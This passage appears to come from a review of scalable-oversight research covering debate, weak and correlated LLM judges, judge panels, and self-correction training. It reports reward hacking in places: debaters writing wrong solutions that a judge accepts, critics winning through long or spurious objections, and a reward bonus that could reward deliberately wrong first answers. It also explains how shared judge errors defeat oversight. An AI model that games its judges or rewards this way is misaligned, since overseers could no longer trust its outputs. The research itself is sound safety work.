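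In June 2025 Beth Barnes, who had described the original problem with Christiano, commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving. Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes argued that a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but that the difficulty was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples. Irving agreed, and the summary leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes's comment concerned the uncorrected version, but the correction does not settle this question either.

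Other commenters asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, or if human judges are consistently biased. Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows, which is plausible if both are copies of one model, and that human bias could undermine it. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says debate still needs good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough possible strategies.

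### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

A judge can also question one model without a second model to argue against it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a procedure in which a person accepts a model's claim only after it passes enough checks. In the paper's main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. The organiser then repeatedly picks a requirement at random and checks it by comparing the schedule with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails, and does not count the model's explanations towards accepting it.

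How many checks are enough depends on how often a false claim would pass one. Suppose that a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and that the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c. Even if a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, its chance of passing is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person multiplies the q̄ values of all passed checks and accepts the claim once the product falls to the level of risk they are willing to take. The risk of accepting a false claim then stays below that level, whatever the model outputs.

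The procedure works well for checking the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers). The person multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time. Someone who never makes a mistake needs five passes to get the risk of accepting a wrong product below 5%, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%. Someone who performs 90% of checks correctly has a q̄ of 0.55 and needs six passes. But the chance of performing all six correctly could be as low as 0.9⁶, or 53%, so this person might reject almost half of all true claims.

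The schedule is a harder case because random checks easily miss a rare fault. If only one of 1,000 requirements fails, the organiser would need about 3,000 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, three times as many as checking every requirement once. A single hidden flaw in a long argument can be missed in the same way, so the procedure does not solve the obfuscated-arguments problem. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult exam questions, with a second model in place of the person. For some pairs of models, the answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for others they were not.

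### When debate helped the judge

Early experiments with language models gave mixed results. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), also tried tasks in which the judge could see the whole problem, such as mathematics and coding. The benefit was smaller on these tasks, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone. Some of the gain in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

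Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Such studies often require consultants to defend a wrong answer half the time, which can make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this by having a strong model solve a problem and argue for its own solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks, with solutions checked by tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers.

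They scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge is 70% accurate but never catches an error. For each kind of verdict,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "right", this judge has 70 hits, 30 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 is 140/170, or 0.82. For "wrong", it has no hits, so its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.41.

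| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
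| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

Debate helped three of the five pairings and made no significant difference to the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable. In the three pairings that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, without judges rejecting many more of the right ones.

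Two conditions held wherever debate helped. The first is that the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic had almost no such advantage. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at finding them, because that was true in all five pairings.

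The second condition is that the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Where debate helped, judges did some checking of their own in 91–100% of the correct verdicts they gave after reading a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Neither condition held for these two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

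Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. On the three pairings, judges who saw only the solution and this critique agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not achieve the same result on the programming tasks, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. For labelling answers, a developer could therefore save most of the cost of a full debate by asking for one independent critique, much like those from the critics that advise people.

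Judges who saw a critic ended up about as accurate as the critic, within three points of macro-F1, so their accuracy depended on a critic that nobody had trained to win. The experiment also cannot show how debate would work on fuzzy tasks. A developer who wants to judge research plans has no answer key for testing the first condition. The second condition may also be harder to meet. A judge can run a program on an input that supposedly breaks it, but might have to do a proposed experiment to check whether it has a hidden flaw.

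### Judges who start with the wrong answer

Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technical topics. They recruited participants so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

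Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while in a separate consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so the groups' final scores differ less than their changes do. Guessing would score 50%, so even after a debate these judges were far from reliable. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy beyond what the debate alone achieved.

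Results for model judges were mixed. When the judges were not instructed to hold any belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, because the debate had given it more material to defend the mistake.

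The best format may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and present the judge with a consensus. For one pair of models, the procedure beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but lost by about 3% with two stronger ones. A weak judge may find an agreed account easier to follow than a dispute, but then no opponent would be there to expose an error that both models share.

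### Training models to debate

None of these experiments trained the debaters, although Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Training might produce better objections, or it might teach the critic to mislead the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. One Gemini model learned both roles, writing solutions as Alice and criticising them as Bob. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that solved about 67% of the problems on its own and did not change during training. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

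In a comparison run without Bob, Alice soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with Bob, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers instead. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

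This result required a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. Without one, the critiques grew longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques whether or not they were right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop Bob from explaining a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge by default. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

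Letting Alice reply to Bob helped when the judge was even weaker, so rebuttals may be useful in training even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests. But the researchers could check the judge's verdicts against the answers to the mathematics problems. On a fuzzy task, a developer might still notice a critic that wins almost every debate, but a gradual decline in the judge's accuracy would be much harder to see because Alice's rising reward would look like progress.

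## How much a weaker or similar checker can establish

A developer working on a fuzzy task can have a model judge every answer, but may know the ground truth for only a few. A judge weaker than the model it grades can err in a consistent direction, and correcting for this takes at least half as many known answers as the developer would need without a judge. A judge similar to the model may accept the same false claims as the model, which leaves nobody a reason to recheck them.

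### Grading with a weaker judge

Suppose a judge grades two models on 100 yes-or-no questions by marking every answer that differs from its own as wrong. The judge is right on 80 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 more, so B is the better model. But A differs from the judge on 5 questions and scores 95, while B differs on 15 and scores 85.

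*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, on yes-or-no questions, a judge model completely reverses the ranking of the models it grades if they all correctly answer every question the judge does. Real models only approximately meet this condition. In the paper's test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Llama 3 70B graded the ten best models on a public leaderboard. It knew the right answer to 79% of the questions, but its ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

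A more accurate judge may not solve the problem. A judge that is right 90% of the time could make all its errors in favour of one model and against another. One score would then be 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low, so only a true difference of more than 20 points would guarantee the correct ranking. For two models 2 points apart, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

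Random errors do much less harm. If the judge's 20 mistakes in the example were unrelated to which questions the models get right, A would score about 71 and B about 77. Both scores would be too low, but the order would be correct. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that had the correct answer to only 60% of MMLU questions and picked a wrong answer at random for the rest, and it ranked the models almost perfectly.

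Real judges make systematic errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the best model from each company to grade the others. Each judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it counted a wrong answer as right when it had given the same answer. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

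Choosing a judge from another company does not remove the bias. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the researchers found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

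### What a few known answers can repair

A small random sample of ground truth is enough to remove the bias. Suppose that a judge has graded a model's answers to 10,000 questions and the developer knows the correct answers to 200 of them. The developer can estimate the model's true score as

T + λ · (J_all − J_sample)

where T is the true score on the 200 questions, J_all and J_sample are the judge's average scores on all the questions and on the 200, and λ sets how much the judge counts. If the model truly scores 94% on the sample, and the judge gives it 87% there but 85% overall, the sample was probably a little easy. With λ = 0.5 the estimate is 94 + 0.5 × (85 − 87) = 93%.

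The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both averages equally. The judge can only reduce the random error that comes from having a small sample. With unlimited verdicts and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of what it would be without the judge. Here ρ is the correlation, across the model's answers, between the judge's score and the true score. The 200 known answers therefore do the work of at most

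200 / (1 − ρ²)

answers, which is 267 if ρ is 0.5 and about 1,050 if ρ is 0.9. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if it picks the questions at random and uses nothing about the judge except its verdicts. For models A and B, ρ² is only 0.009. The judge that was right on 80 of 100 questions would save less than 1% of the known answers.

The saving is also limited when the judge is no more accurate than the model. Suppose the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge is wrong about at least 10 of the answers. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10 right ones. The 80 answers it approves are then all right, and half of the 20 it rejects are wrong. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so without the judge the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per answer. With the judge, the approved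 answers have zero variance and the rejected ones have 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 each, which averages 0.05 over all 100. The saving is therefore a factor of 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8.

For a model with accuracy b, the same calculation gives a factor of 2b, which approaches 2 as b approaches 1. Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor cannot exceed 2, no matter how the judge's errors are distributed. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

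In their experiments, the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, the factor stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B, and exceeded 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts in choosing the better of two chat answers, the factor came close to 2 for some models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was below 2 even when the strongest model graded the weakest. Using probabilities instead of the judge's yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the factor still didn't reach 2 when the graded model was better than the judge.

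The limit applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, but not when checking is easier or when the judge has help from a critic that is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The limit rises to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

Another way around the limit is to accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using the known answers to restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. When they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. An unbiased method would need about 43% more labels to achieve that improvement. The improvement was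 largest when labels were scarce, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels a developer needs by an order of magnitude.

All of these results are about measuring a model's average score, and they do not identify which individual answers are wrong. They also require some ground truth, so they offer little help on tasks where nobody can supply any.

### When two checkers accept the same false claim

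Without ground truth, a developer might ask two models to check each claim and investigate whenever they disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. This method misses false claims that both models accept.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two checkers wrongly accept. If their errors were unrelated, they would both accept a share p₁p₂. Anything above that is the covariance of their errors. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which here are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). The rate of false agreement is therefore

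FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors, not between a judge's score and the true score. For checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 0.5% + ρ × 6.5%.

| Correlation between errors | Both accept, per 1,000 false claims | Better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
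| 0.69, the highest possible | 50 | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the better checker accepts no more false claims than that. At 5%, the other checker adds nothing, because it accepts every false claim the better one accepts. Each checker's error rate is the same in all three rows, so a developer who knows only those rates could misjudge false agreement by a factor of ten.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured false agreement among 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged fixed claims from five data sets. The researchers recorded each model's yes-or-no answer. They also trained probes, which are linear classifiers that read a verdict from the model's activations, and fitted them in two different ways.

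| Type of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Taking the second checker from another family reliably lowered the correlation but hardly changed false agreement, partly because two of the families contained only one model each, and these two models were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, it was still about a percentage point lower for cross-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family only weakly predicts how good a second checker it will be.

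The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the less correlated checker accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, that share rises back to 9.5%. A developer who picks an unfamiliar model for variety can easily cancel this benefit if the model is less accurate.

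Reading activations helped more, but only by making the checkers more accurate. When both methods were set to accept the same share of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the models' answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors. The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled claims.

### A test that needs no labels

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some cases where checkers agree on a false claim, without knowing which claims are true. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so a checker that accepts both has made a mistake. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and the developer can count these cases.

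Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false in each, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The test shows that false agreement is at least 6%, when it is really 10%. In the other 4, at least one checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which is consistent and, without labels, looks the same as a correct answer. No analysis of unlabelled verdicts can reveal a shared mistake of this kind, because the verdicts would be the same if the other claim were the true one.

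In the payroll example, two checkers that both learned an outdated overtime law would pass the test every time, because they would accept "This payslip is correct" and reject "This payslip is incorrect". The test works best on models that say yes too readily. After the researchers corrected for that habit, it found 30–78% of the false agreement between models' answers, depending on the data set, and 5–77% of that between probes. Training a model to answer consistently can reduce what the test finds without reducing false agreement. The two claims in each pair must also contradict each other, since accepting both is not an error if both are true.

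The test cannot find the remaining cases, so a developer may want to know which agreed claims to review first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked them by the confidence of the less certain probe. Among the least certain 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. A classifier trained to recognise false agreement did better in some cases but worked much less well on unfamiliar data sets.

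These figures may be optimistic for oversight because the claims came from existing data sets. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors could overlap more when one model checks another model's text. The overlap could be greater still when models check answers from models in their own family.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Models' errors seem to become more correlated as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate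 models that had neither in common.

Comparing with random choice can overstate how similar the models are, because question writers often include an especially tempting wrong option. Some of the overlap may come from the questions rather than from how developers train the models. Either cause makes a second model less useful for catching mistakes. Some pairs, however, agree suspiciously often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced a connection.

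Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models using a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. For example, two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers subtracted this expected agreement and compared only models of similar accuracy from different developers. The most capable models still made the most similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain the trend. In weak-to-strong supervision, strong models gained less from a supervisor whose errors resembled their own.

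Both studies predate the current generation of models, but a recent comparison is consistent with them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alongside Jev, a model that returns only probabilities. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these verdicts may reflect a different reading of the rating scale rather than mistakes, because Jev and the other judges were generally stricter than the human raters. Using a language model to recheck Jev's uncertain verdicts improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

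Forecasting provides weaker evidence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Part of this correlation doesn't come from shared flaws, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

### Panels of judges

Developers often combine several judges by majority vote. If the judges erred independently and each was right more often than not, adding judges would bring the panel's accuracy on yes-or-no questions as close to 100% as anyone wanted. Correlated errors limit how far this works. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

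k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the ground truth. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. The first five provided almost 2 of those. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

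| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relations between sentences, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chat answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first set, the panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar, and keeping only one judge from each family did not help. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

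The relation between sentences can be ambiguous, so some disagreement with the human majority may not be error. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. All the tasks involved choosing from a few fixed options, and errors may overlap less in other work, such as reviewing code.

Panels can still help. A developer without ground truth cannot know which single judge is best, so it is fairer to compare the panel with a judge picked at random. On the first set, the panel scored 72.0%, while the nine judges averaged 67.5% individually. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 judge configurations for labelling products in online shops. By the same formula, the panel was worth about 2.6 votes, yet it was more accurate than any of its members. Repeating one model adds much less. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026),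 the errors of repeated Qwen3 judges had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and using five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Unanimity still has some value. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest, so a split vote is a good reason to look more closely, but a unanimous vote is not proof.

The judges' scores cannot show how large their shared error is, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose that every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may have overrated it by 3. In both cases the scores are the same and the judges agree completely. Averaging the scores removes errors that differ from judge to judge, but not the error they share.

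Selecting answers by their scores makes shared errors more harmful. If a developer generates K answers and keeps the one that the panel rates highest, that answer is likely to be one that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that, when extreme errors are rare and the judges have no general tendency to score too high, the expected overrating is at most

√(2v · ln K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this limit by 73%. Nine independent judges would lower it by two-thirds compared with a single judge, but nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 lower it by only about a third. Training a model against a panel exerts a similar pressure, so a panel that is adequate for grading finished work may not be adequate as a source of rewards.

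Measuring the shared error requires evidence from outside the panel. One stronger judge is not enough, because its own mistakes look the same as an error shared by all the other judges. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the panel with two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as a mechanical test and a separate judge. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses outside evidence case by case, estimating which of a panel's agreements are likely to be false and sending those claims to be checked against source documents.

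## Teaching a model to correct its own errors

A model that reviews its own answer is the extreme case of a checker that resembles the model it checks, because the two have exactly the same training. Developers ask for such reviews anyway, since a second pass takes little compute and needs no supervisor. If self-review worked on fuzzy tasks, it could do much of the checking that weak supervisors cannot.

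Many reported successes in self-correction involve outside information. A model that writes a payroll program can run it, read the error message and repair the faulty line. A search result or a proof checker's rejection can also help. In these cases, the model learns from an outside source that its answer is wrong. Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for the stricter case, in which the model has only the question and its own first answer and must decide whether anything needs correcting.

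### When a second look helps

When a model revises its own answers, accuracy improves only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, just as when a person checks them. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and b the share of right answers that it makes wrong, then (1 − a)f must be greater than ab. A model that is right 95% of the time and makes 1% of its right answers wrong therefore has to correct more than 19% of its wrong ones.

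Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted fixed and broken answers for 29 open models. Two of the results show how much the starting accuracy matters:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, questions about a passage | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

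Both models fixed the same share of their errors. The larger one changed a far smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it had so many more right answers to begin with. Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

A developer could try to have the model revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the passage questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But when Qwen3-Coder-30B revised all its answers on causal reasoning, its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, and selective revision produced none of this gain. Zhang calls these classifier results exploratory. Training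 the classifiers also requires questions with known answers.

### Why early successes did not hold up

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the best-known early successes came from methods that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one and gives it another try at every wrong answer. They repeated the procedure with and without this help, having the model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again.

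| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two | With known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

GPT-4 got only 9 of 200 mathematics questions wrong, so it had little to gain from a review. The first review changed at least 8 right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice common-sense questions, the wrong options often looked relevant, and the request for a review may have led GPT-3.5 towards one of them.

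Huang and colleagues identified two other ways in which studies had overstated the benefit. One was an unequal comparison. Three copies of a model that criticised one another's answers over two rounds, producing nine responses, scored 83.0% on school mathematics, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%. The other was a poor first prompt. In a writing task, the first prompt left out instructions that the request for feedback contained. With a more complete first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

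### Rewarding the correction

These models had no special training in self-correction. An obvious way to teach the skill is to collect cases in which a model turned a wrong answer into a right one and train it to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They also tried pairing wrong answers with separately generated right ones, and adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same.

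| Training | First answer | Second answer | Problems fixed | Problems broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
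| Two-stage reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns give shares of all problems. Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the examples contained mistakes the model made before training, and the trained model made different ones. As training went on, it got better at correcting the old mistakes and worse at correcting its new ones. Second, the model learned to leave its answers unchanged, most completely in the fifth row, where it corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong.

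Reinforcement learning solves the first problem because the model practises on answers it has just written. On its own, it does not solve the second, because a model can get the full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. On the training problems, this works as well as learning to correct.

Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. In the first, they rewarded only the second answer and used a strong KL penalty to keep the first answers close to those of the original model. Since the model could not improve its first answer, it had to learn to improve on it. In the second stage, they rewarded both answers and added a bonus for progress:

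r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, preferably above 1. With α = 2, for example, the totals are:

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

The formula gives the highest reward to a wrong answer followed by a right one, so a model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. The model showed no sign of this, since the accuracy of its first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the improvement from the first answer to the second.

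In mathematics, most of the benefit came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The trained model did this on 14.4 percentage points fewer of the problems than the original model, and it fixed only 1.2 points more. In programming, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, more of the benefit came from fixing wrong answers. The share of problems fixed rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share changed from correct to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. The researchers trained for only one round of correction, so later rounds may work less well. The training rewards depended on having the correct answers, but the model did not need them in use.

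### Training a model to judge its own work

Revision depends on the model recognising which answers are wrong, so another approach trains that ability directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models solve mathematics problems, then rewarded them only for correctly judging their own solutions. Each batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

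Training a model to solve problems barely improved its ability to judge its own solutions, but training it to judge also made it better at solving. Across six problem-solving tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% after training only as a judge and 38.9% after training only as a solver. Its solutions were about a quarter as long after judge training as after solver training. Judge training also raised the accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, at judging another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%, while solver training raised it only to 46.0%.

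A written proof is harder to check than a final answer, which can be compared with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs written in ordinary prose. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trained a verifier to predict those scores. Because the verifier could correctly give a bad proof a low score while inventing the reasons, DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to assess whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

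The developers then trained a model to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. When they asked it to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore also rewarded honest self-assessment:

R = 0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis)

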